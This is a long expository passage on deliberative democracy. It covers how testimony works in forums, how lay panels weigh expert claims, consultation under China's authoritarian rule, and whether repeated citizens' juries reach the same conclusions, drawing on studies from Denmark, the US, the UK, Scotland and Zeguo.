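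Anger and anxiety seem to have different effects. In experiments published in 2010, Michael MacKuen and colleagues found that people who felt anxious about a political issue became more open to opposing views and to compromise, while angry people were more inclined to defend the views they already held. The participants were reading news alone, so the effects might differ in a forum with a good facilitator. Frightening people to make them more open-minded would still be a mistake, because an open-minded person can believe a false alarm.

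Whether an emotion helps or harms a discussion can depend on who is expected to hide it. If a group tolerates an official's irritation but treats a claimant's as a sign that she is unreasonable, it violates the condition that participants have equal standing, even if everyone thinks they are only keeping the discussion civil.

### When a vivid case misleads

The most serious objection to stories is that people draw general conclusions from unusual cases. In 1980 the psychologists Ruth Hamill, Timothy Wilson and Richard Nisbett asked students to read a magazine article about a woman who had been on welfare for many years. Some learned that her case was typical, and others learned that most people left welfare much sooner. Both groups came away with less favorable views of welfare recipients than students who hadn't read the article, and knowing that her case was unusual made little difference.

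This is worrying for forums because even if Tom is completely honest and everything he says is true, the panel may still go wrong by redesigning the whole system around a mistake that affects one claimant in 50,000.

Statistics can weaken the pull of a single case, but this doesn't always help. In an experiment published in 2007, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic gave people $5 and invited them to donate some of it to fight hunger in Africa. On average, those who read about one hungry girl gave $2.38, those who read only statistics about millions of people gave $1.14, and those who saw both gave $1.43. The statistics seem to have reduced people's sympathy for the girl without making them care much more about the millions.

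Unlike the people in these experiments, members of a forum can ask an expert how common a problem is and hear from someone with a different experience. Organizers can help by choosing several contrasting cases. At the Irish assembly on abortion, for instance, members listened to recordings of six women describing their own experiences. Six people can't represent a population, but hearing from several makes it harder to mistake one person's experience for the typical one.

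Stories can also put pressure on listeners. People are often reluctant to question someone who has just described a painful loss, even if they doubt only the policy that person supports. Dryzek points out that group norms can limit which stories are acceptable. If three members of a panel on drunk driving have lost relatives, a fourth member whose son is in prison for causing a crash may say nothing.

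### A test for testimony

Dryzek proposes two tests for any form of communication. It must not involve coercion or the threat of it, and it must connect the particular case to something more general. Bächtiger and colleagues would admit a story if it does at least one of three things: supplies information or perspectives the group would otherwise miss, helps people make their case when they would otherwise be at an unfair disadvantage, or builds the trust and respect that deliberation needs. Together with the evidence on unusual cases, these ideas suggest four questions a facilitator could ask about Tom's story.

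1. What does it add? The panel may not have known that one missed letter can stop someone's payments. A fifth story about missed letters would add less, unless the speaker had not yet had a proper hearing.
2. What does it imply for the decision? It might support a rule that the office must try to contact people twice before it stops their money.
3. How common is the problem? One case is enough to show that something can happen, but the panel needs figures before it concludes that it happens often.
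4. Can people disagree with the conclusion without seeming to attack Tom? If they can't, his story has ended the discussion instead of informing it.

A story doesn't have to be typical to pass. If a second letter costs almost nothing, the panel could reasonably recommend one to prevent a rare disaster. But if Tom wanted to abolish all checks on claims, how often such mistakes happen would matter a great deal, and so would cases of fraud.

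Bächtiger and colleagues suggest that stories can come early, when people are still getting comfortable with one another, as long as the group later weighs arguments and counterarguments systematically. They would call the whole process deliberative only if at least one stage met the strict standard. If a facilitator interrupted Tom to ask for statistics, only people who already knew how to build a policy argument could safely speak, which is the problem Sanders and Young identified. The other members can get the statistics themselves by asking the benefits office how many letters go astray.

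## Can lay people deliberate well on technical questions?

Members of a panel on disability benefits can ask how many letters get lost and understand the answer. If they had to advise on a new pesticide instead, one toxicologist might tell them that the traces left on food are harmless, and another that they may damage children's nervous systems. The members couldn't repeat the animal studies, and few could tell whether the statistics were sound, so they would have to decide which toxicologist to trust.

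In ideal deliberation it shouldn't matter who makes an argument, but on technical questions lay people often have to consider the source. Blok (2007), in *Experts on public trial*, expects lay panels to judge experts partly by their employer, discipline, speaking skills and manner, and regards this as a precondition of such forums rather than a shortcoming. A panel has good reason to trust a toxicologist less if the pesticide's maker pays her salary or if she can't answer her opponent's main objection, but little reason to trust her more because she speaks well. Politicians, judges, and scientists outside their own field have the same problem.

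### A Danish panel on environmental economics

Danish consensus conferences tackled this problem by having lay people question experts in public. For its 1995 *Consensus Conference on Gene Therapy*, for example, the Danish Board of Technology asked a lay panel whether Denmark should allow the treatment. In May 2003 the Board chose a more unusual subject, the work of environmental economists, who put prices on things like clean water so that governments can compare a policy's benefits with its costs.

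The subject was already political. Denmark's right-of-center government had promised "more environment for money", cut environmental spending and set up an institute for cost–benefit analysis under Bjørn Lomborg, a statistician whom many environmentalists distrusted. Blok followed the conference, which went through the Board's usual steps:

1. The Board recruited the panel. Many organizers now use a lottery, but the Context Institute describes the Board advertising in newspapers and asking volunteers to write a letter about themselves. It then picked about 15 people who roughly reflected the population and had no special knowledge of the topic or stake in it.
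2. A planning committee of six to eight experts approved the introductory material and suggested speakers.
3. The citizens wrote their questions and chose experts from the committee's suggestions.
4. The experts answered in public. In 2003 there were 19 of them, including nine economists, several natural and political scientists, an environmental sociologist and a representative of a nature conservation group.
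5. The citizens withdrew to write their report, for which Marris and Joly (1999), in *Between Consensus and Citizens*, say a panel has about 24 hours.

The panel accepted environmental economics as a useful tool if economists stated their uncertainties publicly, experts from other disciplines helped design and check the studies, and politicians kept responsibility for the goals. It also objected that surveys of what people would pay for a cleaner environment treat them as consumers rather than citizens.

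The panel noticed that the economists disagreed about the discount rate, the percentage by which they reduce the value of future costs and benefits for each year of delay. If r is the rate and t the number of years, then

value today = future cost / (1 + r)^t

Suppose pollution will cause a million kroner of damage in 100 years. At a discount rate of 1 percent, preventing it is worth about 370,000 kroner today. At 3 percent it is worth about 52,000, and at 5 percent about 7,600. Economists who agree on everything else can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same policy. The panel worried that someone could manipulate the results, and wanted economists to agree on a rate.

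This is an impressive point for newcomers to reach, and they weren't overawed by the economists. The Board's project coordinator told Blok that panel members lost some respect for the economists, who seemed unable to listen to their concerns. Some of the economists complained afterward that the citizens wouldn't listen. But Blok had no access to the panel's private discussions, so his account is better evidence of what the citizens concluded than of why they concluded it.

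Parliament's environmental policy group never discussed the report, which the coordinator called unusual and disappointing. The Board itself didn't last much longer. It began as a temporary body in 1986 and became a permanent public institution in 1995, according to EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*. (EPTA is a network of European bodies that advise parliaments on technology.) Participedia counts more than 20 consensus conferences between 1987 and 2011. In November 2011 the heads of the Board's sister organizations protested a plan to close it in an open letter to the Danish parliament (EPTA 2011). The state abolished it anyway, and in June 2012 a nonprofit foundation that has to earn its own income replaced it. The Danish Board of Technology has since joined another organization to form Democracy X.

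### The first American panel

Americans first tried the Danish model in April 1997, when 15 people from the Boston area met at Tufts University to discuss telecommunications and the future of democracy. *Evaluating the Impact of the First U.S. Citizens' Panel* (Guston 1998) draws on interviews with 37 people, including 14 of the panelists, seven to nine months later. Nine of the 14 said they had learned some or a lot about telecommunications, and all of them had followed the subject since. Most reported something specific, such as how websites use cookies and what this means for privacy.

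Nobody could name any effect on policy. The organizers had mainly wanted to see whether the method would work in the United States, and the panelists had chosen to avoid issues already before Congress. Five of the 14 panelists weren't satisfied with their report, and one said they had been "rushing in the end". These are people's own accounts, and nobody tested what the panelists knew before and after.

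### Six panels on human enhancement

A larger American experiment did include such tests. In March 2008 the National Citizens' Technology Forum asked 74 people at six sites, from New Hampshire to California, how the country should manage technologies that might enhance human abilities, such as brain implants. *National Citizens' Technology Forum* (Hamlett, Cobb and Guston, 2008) describes the month-long process. Participants read a 61-page briefing and met locally for a weekend. They then joined people from the other sites for nine two-hour online sessions, some with experts, and met locally again to write a report that everyone at their site could accept.

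All six groups doubted that existing regulation was adequate, and five wanted research to prioritize treating disease over enhancement. Participants answered an average of 4.0 of six factual questions correctly before the forum and 5.3 afterward. Their confidence also became better founded. Their average score rose from 3.7 to 9.0 on a scale from −6 to 12 that rewarded confident correct answers and penalized confident mistakes.

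Participants also formed opinions. The share with no view on whether the benefits of enhancement outweighed the risks fell from 55 to 3 percent. The share who thought the benefits were greater rose from 23 to 46 percent, and the share who thought the risks were greater from 6 to 28 percent. Participants' answers about particular devices became more critical. Opposition to implants that send information from one person's brain to another's rose from 30 to 51 percent, though support for implants that detect disease early stayed at 89 percent.

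In *Creating informed public opinion*, Cobb (2011) found that knowledge scores explained neither participants' opinions nor the changes in them. Learning facts also did not explain changes of opinion in the Tanzanian experiment on natural gas. Cobb suggests that the test may have covered the wrong facts, which is plausible. Some questions only tested definitions, such as what a "transhumanist" is, and knowing the definition gives nobody a reason to support or oppose a brain implant.

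The briefing may also have mattered because it included fictional scenes from the future, which scientists had checked for technical plausibility. In one, people with a brain chip receive information overnight but gradually lose the ability to sleep without a device attached to their head and neck. Opposition to technology that sends information to people while they sleep rose from 27 to 40 percent. Some participants may have been rejecting the side effects, which the story's writers had made up.

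Cobb also found no consistent movement toward the extremes and concluded that social pressure didn't explain the changes of opinion. That conclusion is too strong, because each site had at most 14 people in the analysis and pressure can push a group in any direction. Cobb had helped to run the forum, which had no control group, and 12 of the 85 people who attended the first meeting skipped the final survey. The gains in knowledge are probably too large for these problems to explain, but the changes of opinion are harder to interpret.

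### GM Nation?

In the summer of 2003, the British government tried to involve far more people by sponsoring GM Nation?, a six-week national debate on whether farmers should grow genetically modified crops commercially. The government promised to consider lay views as well as expert advice in its decision, according to *On evaluating the GM Nation?* (Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues, 2006).

*Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* (Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, 2005) describes two parts of the debate. Anyone could attend the open meetings, which drew an estimated 20,000 people, and 36,553 completed questionnaires came in through the meetings and the website. The organizers also recruited 77 people from a cross-section of the population into ten small groups, leaving out anyone who knew a lot about the controversy or was involved in it, as the Open University explains.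 Each group met twice, and in the two weeks between meetings, members explored the subject on their own and kept diaries of what they found.

People who chose to join the open debate were overwhelmingly hostile to the crops. The recruited groups began much less certain. By their second meeting they were more willing to accept some possible benefits, especially for medicine and poor countries, but also more worried about the risks. The questionnaires alone would have made the public's opinion look settled, but the small groups suggested that people were undecided and grew more cautious as they looked into the subject.

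The small groups are better evidence of what uninvolved people think, even though the questionnaires outnumber their members by more than 400 to one. But the groups had only 77 people, too few for precise estimates. Members also chose much of their own reading, at a time when newspapers were full of the controversy, and didn't cross-examine a balanced panel of experts as participants in a consensus conference do. They could have grown more cautious because they found good reasons to or because they read alarming headlines.

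### Should medical AI explain itself?

In February 2019, two citizens' juries in Manchester and Coventry considered whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if this makes them less accurate. As van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) report in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, each jury had 18 members and lasted five days. After hearing from experts, the jurors chose among three systems in four scenarios. System A was less accurate than a human expert but could fully explain its reasoning. System B matched a human expert and could say which factors were important but not how. System C was more accurate than a human expert but gave no explanation. The table combines the votes of both juries.

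| Scenario | A: least accurate, full explanation | B: in between | C: most accurate, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice (risk of reoffending) | 15 | 13 | 8 |

The jurors had sensible reasons for treating the cases differently. A wrong diagnosis can kill, and they heard that stroke patients rarely ask how doctors reached the diagnosis. A rejected job applicant can use an explanation to do better next time. In the criminal justice scenario, many jurors doubted that a machine could judge something as complicated as whether a person would reoffend, and wanted people to be able to challenge its decisions.

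The scenarios may also explain part of the difference. For the medical cases, the jurors heard from people close to the patients' side, including someone waiting for a kidney. For the other two, they heard from people who would use the systems, such as recruitment agency staff, but not from a rejected applicant or a defendant. Van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge that this may have affected the votes. Hearing from a defendant who had spent months in custody because of a wrong prediction might have made accuracy seem more urgent.

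The organizers also invented the accuracy figures, to give jurors a clear choice rather than to match the performance of real systems. Van der Veer and colleagues point out that a simple model people can understand is sometimes about as accurate as a complex one, so there isn't always a trade-off. The votes show what these jurors would choose if the more accurate system couldn't explain its decisions, but not how often people face that choice.

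It is also unclear how much the five days of deliberation contributed, because the jurors didn't vote on the scenarios beforehand. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* describes a survey experiment in which people read short definitions and then used a slider to trade accuracy against interpretability. They also tended to put accuracy first, without any discussion.

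In 2023 Stacy Carter and colleagues asked a jury of 30 Australians a more open question: under which circumstances, if any, should their health system use AI to detect or diagnose disease? The jurors could set their own conditions instead of choosing among ready-made systems, and they called for a charter to govern AI in health care, among other safeguards. An open question gives organizers less control over the answer, but it doesn't show what people would give up when two good things conflict.

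### Who chooses the experts

A panel that can't check technical claims depends heavily on whoever chooses its experts. Even the Danish panels could choose experts only from the planning committee's suggestions. At the 1997 American panel, six of the twelve steering committee members were also among the 16 experts. This overlap doesn't necessarily mean that anyone tilted the discussion, but people in both roles are poorly placed to notice which views are missing. The 2003 Danish panel heard no ecological economists, who question many of environmental economists' assumptions. Blok points out that we can't know whether hearing from them would have changed the outcome.

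How organizers present the subject can matter as much as the speakers. The Danish briefing assumed that environmental economics would become more influential, which made rejecting it look unrealistic. Blok thinks this helps explain why the panel answered "yes, but" instead of "no". The panel had much less say in whether the government should use the method than in how it should use it.

Panels can also adopt the outlook of a single expert. The Danish report repeated parts of the environmental sociologist's talk almost word for word, including the distinction between consumers and citizens. The panel may have just borrowed her language, or she may have had the best argument. She had worked with the economists' own survey methods, so she could criticize them without seeming ignorant, and her suggestion of a zero discount rate led the economists to reveal how much they disagreed. Researchers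 could test the influence of experts by randomly assigning similar panels to hear different experts.

Hearing rival experts together gives a panel some protection, because when experts speak one after another, the panel may never learn how an earlier speaker would have answered a later one. In *Telecommunications and the future of democracy*, Sclove regrets that the American panel had to drop the session in which Danish panels question all the experts at once and use them to challenge one another. The organizers couldn't afford to pay the experts to stay.

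### Facts and values

One way to limit dependence on experts is to give lay panels only the questions that don't require expertise. On this view, toxicologists should say how likely a pesticide is to harm children, and the panel should say how much risk is acceptable in exchange for cheaper food. Citizens have no special ability to estimate the risk, but they have as good a claim as anyone to decide how much is acceptable. Many experts at the Danish conference accepted a similar division, in which economists supply the facts and politicians supply the values.

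Sociologists of science reply that experts' facts, such as the discount rate, often have value judgments built into them. Economists can measure the return that investors expect, but they cannot measure how much the interests of people in 100 years should count today. If an economist picks 3 percent and gives the panel a single figure, the economist has already made that judgment for the panel. In the criminal justice scenario, too, the juries received the system's accuracy as a fact. But a system that predicts arrests accurately may predict crimes poorly if the police watch some neighborhoods more closely than others. One juror gave accuracy less weight in that scenario because the data were so subjective.

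Lay members sometimes notice such judgments, but the evidence that they can reliably separate a factual dispute from a dispute about values is thin. The Danish panel mostly separated technical questions from ethical ones, and asked the economists to agree on a discount rate as if the remaining disagreement were mainly technical. Observers can confuse the two as well. A member of the American steering committee came away convinced that there was no evidence that computers improve learning in schools, and thought the panel was wrong to want every school connected. Guston asks whether the panel missed this fact or cared about something other than test results. Its members might have thought that poor children should have the same access as rich ones, regardless of the effect on their grades.

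The sociologists are right that panels shouldn't have to accept experts' figures as neutral. But facts and values can be hard to separate in some questions without being inseparable in all of them. Whether a pesticide damages nerve cells doesn't depend on anyone's values, and a vote of 15 citizens is poor evidence about it. A panel can reasonably demand that experts say where their conclusions depend on a judgment that other people might make differently. An economist could show the panel the cost of the pollution at discount rates of 1, 3 and 5 percent and explain how much weight each rate gives to harm to people who haven't been born yet.

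## What does deliberation under authoritarian rule achieve?

Members of the Danish panel could criticize their government's economists without risking their jobs or prison. Most research on deliberation comes from countries where people have that freedom. China's Communist Party allows no rival to compete for power, but by 2005 officials in the city of Wenling had held more than a thousand public discussion meetings. That year a township in Wenling also held a deliberative poll.

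### Thirty projects in Zeguo

Zeguo is an industrial township near China's east coast. In 2005 it had about 120,000 permanent residents and as many migrants. Its officials had listed 30 possible infrastructure projects that would cost about 137 million yuan in total, but they expected to raise only about 40 million. The township's party secretary, Jiang Zhaohua, had attended a conference on deliberative democracy the year before, according to Frenkiel (2020), in *Participatory budgeting and political representation in China*. The political scientist Baogang He helped him turn the choice of projects into a deliberative poll.

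Fishkin, He and colleagues (2010) report in *Deliberative Democracy in an Unlikely Place* that township leaders promised in advance to fund whatever residents rated highest. A committee that included Jiang and a city propaganda official arranged for experts to study the projects and draft briefing materials. Fishkin's team helped prepare the materials, which gave arguments for and against each project.

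The organizers drew 275 people at random from the household register and offered them 50 yuan, about $6. On April 9, 257 of them came, a higher turnout than organizers elsewhere usually get, and 235 completed the final survey. But households could decide which member took part, so two-thirds of the participants were men. Migrant workers joined only in later rounds.

The event lasted only one day but otherwise followed the usual design of a deliberative poll, with local high school teachers moderating 16 small groups. Participants rated each project from 0 to 10 a few weeks beforehand and again at the end.

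| Project | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First stage of sewage treatment for the whole township | 8.9 | 9.7 |
| Sewage treatment at Danyan | 7.5 | 9.1 |
| Wenchang Main Avenue, a road through several villages | 8.3 | 9.2 |
| Shuangchen Road, second stage, linking factories to main roads | 6.0 | 4.7 |
| Wenchang Park, second stage, part of a showpiece town square | 5.2 | 3.5 |

Support generally shifted from projects that served a few villages to those that would benefit the whole township. The correlation between how widely a project's benefits would spread and its change in rating was 0.66. Fishkin and colleagues take this shift as a sign of growing public spirit. On four factual questions, the share of correct answers rose from 31 to 42 percent. Support for roads serving single villages fell most among participants who knew the most afterward, but knowledge did not detectably explain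 the rise in support for sewage treatment.

The local people's congress, which formally approves the budget, accepted the list, with 84 of its 92 deputies voting in favor, according to Stanford Magazine's *It's Their Call*. The government then built the twelve top-rated projects and no others. Jiang had not expected the enthusiasm for sewage treatment or the low ratings for roads and for projects meant to improve the town's image.

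### Inequality and polarization in the small groups

To test for domination, Fishkin and colleagues sorted the projects into ten categories and checked whether average ratings moved toward the initial views of privileged participants. Ratings moved away from men's initial views in six categories, from those of more educated participants in five, and from those of business owners and merchants in most. These figures show no sign of domination, but the test covers only ten categories and ignores how far the ratings moved. It also leaves out party officials, who had more power in Zeguo than any merchant. Frenkiel reports that officials watched the discussions without joining in. They therefore would not have argued for their favorite projects, but their presence may have made some participants careful about what they said.

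It is not entirely clear how often the groups polarized. Fishkin and colleagues count 160 combinations of a group and a category, and report that the group's average moved away from the midpoint in 47.5 percent of them, about what chance would produce. Their table gives a figure of zero for sewage treatment, which is almost certainly a mistake, because the average rating rose from 8.3 to 9.2, further from the midpoint of 5. If all 16 groups moved away from the midpoint on sewage treatment, the overall figure would be 57.5 percent. Even then, polarization would be far from universal, and residents who learn what untreated sewage does have good reason to become more extreme about treating it.

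Opinions within groups became more alike in 71 percent of the combinations, more than is usual in deliberative polls. This happened most with projects that would benefit everyone, and the researchers attribute it to public spirit. Some of the convergence may have occurred simply because ratings that are nearly all 9 or 10 cannot be far apart. Conformity could also have contributed. The poll had no control group, and many people skipped questions, so the comparisons for individual projects use answers from 81 to 167 people. The researchers had also helped to run the event.

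### How a ruler can deliberate without sharing power

He and Warren (2017), in *Authoritarian Deliberation in China*, argue that an authoritarian government can ask people for reasons and act on them without contradicting itself, because deliberation and democracy are different things. Deliberation is influence through persuasion. People change their minds because of the reasons they hear, not because of threats or payments. Democracy gives people power over decisions that affect them, through votes and rights that a ruler can't withdraw at will. In authoritarian deliberation, the ruler listens to reasons but keeps the power to decide, including the power to decide what people may discuss.

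He and Warren suggest several motives for officials to hold deliberative forums. Officials who rule by command learn little about what people want, because subordinates have reasons to withhold information. Forums give them some of this information. The forums also draw discontent into meetings that the party controls, protect officials from accusations that developers have bribed them, and spread the blame for painful decisions.

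They describe two possible paths for such a system. On the first, deliberation strengthens authoritarian rule by solving local problems and making decisions seem legitimate, so that people feel less need for elections or independent organizations. On the second, it slowly leads to democracy. Forums produce legitimacy only if the people affected take part and believe they have had some influence, so officials have to keep including more of them. People also come to expect a say, which is hard for a government to take back. And when discussion reveals a conflict it can't resolve, officials can't plausibly claim a consensus and may have to hold a vote.

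He and Warren expected the authoritarian path to prevail in the short term. They knew of no country that had become democratic because its government gradually made deliberation routine. They observed that since Xi Jinping became China's leader in 2012, the party had tightened its control over dissidents and universities while officially encouraging more consultation. Some local governments had begun using citizens' juries to examine complaints about land seizures and compensation, subjects that officials had considered too sensitive ten years earlier.

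### Which path China has taken

Zeguo repeated the poll in 2006, and Jiang put an official in charge of environmental affairs. In 2008 residents discussed the township's whole budget while most deputies to the people's congress watched, and the deputies then adjusted the budget.

Migrants later gained a place in the discussions, and the congress passed rules to protect the process from leaders less sympathetic to it. But Frenkiel, who did fieldwork in Wenling between 2013 and 2020, found that Zeguo had stopped following the strict rules of deliberative polling after 2009. Organizers then drew 100 of the 300 participants from a separate pool of local elites such as village officials, entrepreneurs and lawyers. The congress had rejected the participants' conclusions three times. Most other townships copied a cheaper design from nearby Xinhe, where the participants are mainly volunteers from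 the local elite.

Wenling's budget meetings have lasted two decades. Yan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy capacity matters differently over time*, find that support from political leaders was crucial at the start but has since waned in a more constrained political climate. Trained staff and established procedures have kept the meetings going. He and Warren thought such routines might push a regime toward democracy, but in Wenling they have not changed who holds power.

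The best evidence on how consultation changes citizens comes from a field experiment in Chengdu, reported in *A large-scale field experiment on participatory decision-making in China* (Wu, Mai and colleagues, 2024). The researchers randomly assigned some communities to start participatory budgeting about six months before others. In participatory budgeting, residents propose, discuss and vote on local projects. Interviewers surveyed 7,851 residents in 39 of the communities.

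People in the early communities were 12 percentage points more likely to say they had volunteered and 7 points more likely to say they had voted in neighborhood elections. They were no more likely to have petitioned the government, which a separate group of Chinese respondents rated the riskiest of the nine activities in the survey. The program generally had larger effects on safer activities, but the share of people who expressed opinions through the media rose by almost 6 points, even though respondents also thought this was risky.

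Residents of the early communities saw more need for the central government to improve (1.80 against 1.61 on a scale from 1 to 4), which gives some support to the idea that taking part locally makes people more demanding. They were also slightly more satisfied with the country's policies (4.91 against 4.79 on a scale from 1 to 7), which is what a government hoping to strengthen its rule would want. Both results rely on what people were willing to tell an interviewer, and six months is too short to show the long-term consequences.

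*Deliberation, demobilization, and limited empowerment* (2018) surveyed people who took part in public hearings on prices in Shanghai and found that those who thought more highly of the deliberation were less politically active. The hearings may have satisfied them, or activists may judge official meetings more harshly. The evidence so far favors the authoritarian path. Consultation has made some people more active, but mostly in ways that don't threaten the party.

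### A good meeting in an unfree place

Suppose a township asks residents to rank ten ways of cleaning up a river. The moderators are fair, the experts disagree openly, and everyone gives reasons and listens politely. The worst polluter is a factory owned by a senior official's family, and closing it is not on the list. One participant, Mei, knows about the factory, but her neighbor lost his job after he petitioned against it. She came only because the village leader was writing down who refused.

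The meeting could score very well on most of the measures in this field. The DQI would record justified, respectful speeches, but it doesn't measure sincerity. Tests for polarization and domination would miss the problem because the surveys contain no questions about the factory. The DRI measures whether people's reasons fit their preferences, so participants who had all learned to give the same safe reasons for the same safe options would score highly.

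The meeting still breaks several conditions of ideal deliberation. Under Habermas's conditions, anyone may introduce any assertion, but Mei can't safely introduce the one that matters most. She is silent out of fear, which is coercion even if nobody in the room has threatened her. Her silence also leaves the other participants without a fact they need. If she rates the official's favorite plan a 9 because she thinks she is supposed to, she breaks the sincerity condition too.

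The economist Timur Kuran calls this last problem preference falsification, which means misrepresenting what one wants because of social or political pressure. In a free country, a secret ballot removes much of the pressure that produces false consensus, because participants mainly need to hide their votes from the rest of the group. Mei has to hide her vote from the government that hands out the ballots, so a promise of confidentiality helps only if she believes it.

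Researchers can get around this to some extent with a list experiment. Half the respondents see four harmless statements and say only how many they agree with. The other half do the same with those four plus a sensitive one, such as "I support the government". If the averages are 2.1 and 2.7, about 60 percent of people agree with the sensitive statement, and usually nobody can tell who they are. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick used this method in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024). About 90 percent of their respondents expressed support for the Communist Party when asked directly, but the list experiments put support at 50 to 70 percent.

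The method needs large samples. In a forum the size of Zeguo's, the margin of error would be roughly 26 percentage points either way. It also works only for questions that someone has thought of and is allowed to ask.

Preference falsification probably did not distort the ratings in Zeguo much. Residents had little to fear from saying they disliked a park, and they can't have been following the party secretary's wishes very closely if their answers surprised him. The ratings are decent evidence of what residents wanted from a list of 30 projects, but no evidence of whether they were content to let officials write the list.

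Pressure to attend is harder to judge. Frenkiel writes that opting out is "not an option" for people drawn by lot in Zeguo, and Fishkin and colleagues acknowledge that a legacy of authoritarian rule made recruitment easier. High turnout improves inclusion, and courts in democracies also compel jurors to attend. But jurors can speak freely once they are there, while staying away may be the only safe way for someone in Mei's position to protest.

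Researchers cannot detect these problems from participants' answers alone. They can find out whether participants could add an option, what happened to people who refused to come, and whether the subjects of local petitions ever reach a forum. Organizers in democracies also control agendas, but participants there can complain to a newspaper without being punished.

### Better sewers and a stronger party

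Defenders of China's local forums can point to improvements. Zeguo built sewage works instead of showpiece parks. Xinhe township had planned to spend 700,000 yuan on replacing old vehicles, but the budget discussions led it to move 200,000 of that to the water supply. A Hoover Institution report describes local people's congresses as generally inert, so getting one to question a budget at all is an achievement. Frenkiel concludes that party secretaries in these places find it much harder to make decisions in private.

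Critics reply that the party gains legitimacy while citizens gain no power they can count on. *The politics of authoritarian empowerment*, a study of Chinese price hearings, argues that the hearings let people feel empowered without giving them political power, and that this partial empowerment helps prevent full empowerment. *Consolidating authoritarianism with limited democratic governance* similarly argues that the central government tolerated Wenling's reform because the reform restrained local officials and helped stabilize the regime.

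Both sides are largely right, and Jiang said as much about his own poll: "Although I gave up some final decision-making power, we gain more power back". He thought the process made the chosen projects more legitimate and so easier to carry out. That is a fair exchange for residents who needed sewers, but it lasts only as long as officials want it to. Residents can't vote out a party secretary who stops asking for their opinion, and Frenkiel reports that leadership changes have already interrupted the meetings in Xinhe.

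## Would a second forum reach the same conclusion?

The 235 residents who finished Zeguo's 2005 poll wanted sewage treatment and had little interest in a showpiece park. If their ratings showed what the whole township would want after hearing the arguments, another 235 residents drawn from the same register should have given similar ratings. If the second group had asked for the park, the first result would mostly have reflected who came that day and what happened in the room. The same test applies to any forum that is supposed to show what people would think under good conditions.

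Two forums on the same question can differ because different people take part. The lottery may pick an unusual group, people who accept the invitation may differ from those who refuse, and some drop out before the first day. Forums can also differ in their briefing and witnesses, how the facilitator runs the discussion, and who happens to speak first. An early speech against a plan may discourage its supporters, as a run of guilty votes swayed mock jurors who favored acquittal.

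### What chance alone can do

Suppose that 55 percent of a city's residents would support a congestion charge after deliberating, and organizers draw a perfectly random panel of 100. The standard error, which measures how much the panel's support typically varies by chance, is

√(0.55 × 0.45 / 100) ≈ 0.05

About 95 percent of such panels would therefore show support between 45 and 65 percent. Roughly 13 percent would have a majority against the charge, and another 5 percent would be tied. Two such panels would have opposite majorities about 22 percent of the time. Two juries of 15 would have opposite majorities about 45 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected if coin tosses decided each majority.

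A second forum might therefore reverse a narrow vote. But if 75 percent of residents would support the charge, a random panel of 100 would almost never oppose it.

The calculation treats each member's opinion as independent, but one persuasive member can move several others at once, so real results should vary more than calculated. At the American town halls on the budget deficit, for example, people's opinions shifted with the politics of their randomly assigned tablemates.

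### Three juries on wind farms

*The Importance of Context and the Effect of Information and Deliberation* (Thompson, Escobar and colleagues, 2021) compares citizens' juries in three Scottish towns. Between October 2013 and February 2014, each jury met on two Saturdays to decide what principles should guide wind farm development in Scotland. The juries had the same facilitators and program, and heard witnesses for and against wind power, but two of the five witnesses were different in Coldstream. The table shows the jurors' average scores at the start and end, where a positive score means a favorable opinion.

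| Jury | Wind power in general (−12 to 12) | Wind farms in the area (−14 to 14) | How wind farms are planned (−14 to 14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coldstream: 15 jurors, no wind farm nearby | 2.7 → 0.9 | 0.1 → −0.7 | 4.4 → 2.9 |
| Helensburgh: 14 jurors, small wind farm proposed | 0.4 → −8.2 | −1.3 → −5.9 | 1.4 → −5.7 |
| Aberfeldy: 18 jurors, large wind farm operating | 4.3 → 2.3 | 1.4 → −1.4 | 5.3 → 4.4 |

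All three juries became less favorable on every measure, but their final views differed widely. The Scottish government might have concluded that informed citizens firmly reject wind power if it had relied on the Helensburgh jury alone, whereas the Aberfeldy jury would have led it to conclude that they mildly support it.

Thompson and colleagues think the proposed wind farm helps explain the result in Helensburgh, because people tend to resist unfamiliar changes they had no part in planning. However, many of the jurors there hadn't known about the proposal. A nearby nuclear submarine base employs many local people, and several jurors wanted to prioritize nuclear power, as did one of the witnesses.

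The makeup of the jury is at least as good an explanation. The recruitment company found that most of the people who did not turn up in Helensburgh had expressed moderate support for wind energy. Only one of the remaining jurors was consistently in favor, and that juror reported feeling like "the only one". Most of the fall in support for wind power came on the first day, when jurors heard and questioned the witnesses. The same witnesses hardly changed opinions in Aberfeldy, so the effect of their testimony seems to have depended on who was on the jury.

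Because each town had only one jury, nobody can separate the effect of the town from the effect of who turned up. A second Helensburgh jury that included more of the moderate supporters would have helped show which mattered more.

### Juries with the same brief

Tully, Bozentko and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating the Extent to Which Patients Should Control Access to Patient Records*, came closer to a true repetition. They held two three-day juries in Greater Manchester, each with 17 members, using the same program and five witnesses for both. The juries considered whether a public health body should link patients' hospital and family doctor records, with the names removed, for purposes such as research.

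The first jury voted 17 to 0 to allow this, and the second voted 13 to 4. If the four opponents had been divided between the juries at random, all four would have ended up on the same jury about 10 percent of the time, so the gap could easily be due to chance. By the end of the third day, no juror chose "no" in a private questionnaire. The questionnaire also asked who should have access to the records. The table shows how many of each jury's 17 members said yes before and after deliberating.

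| Who would have access | Jury 1 | Jury 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Health service staff deciding which services to fund | 10 → 15 | 7 → 17 |
| Health service staff studying prescriptions | 15 → 15 | 14 → 17 |
| University staff studying prescriptions | 9 → 15 | 14 → 14 |
| Local authorities planning care homes | 4 → 10 | 6 → 6 |
| A private company comparing deaths after surgery | 5 → 10 | 1 → 6 |
| A drug company considering research on a genetic disease | 7 → 12 | 5 → 10 |
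| An insurance company setting premiums | 2 → 3 | 0 → 1 |

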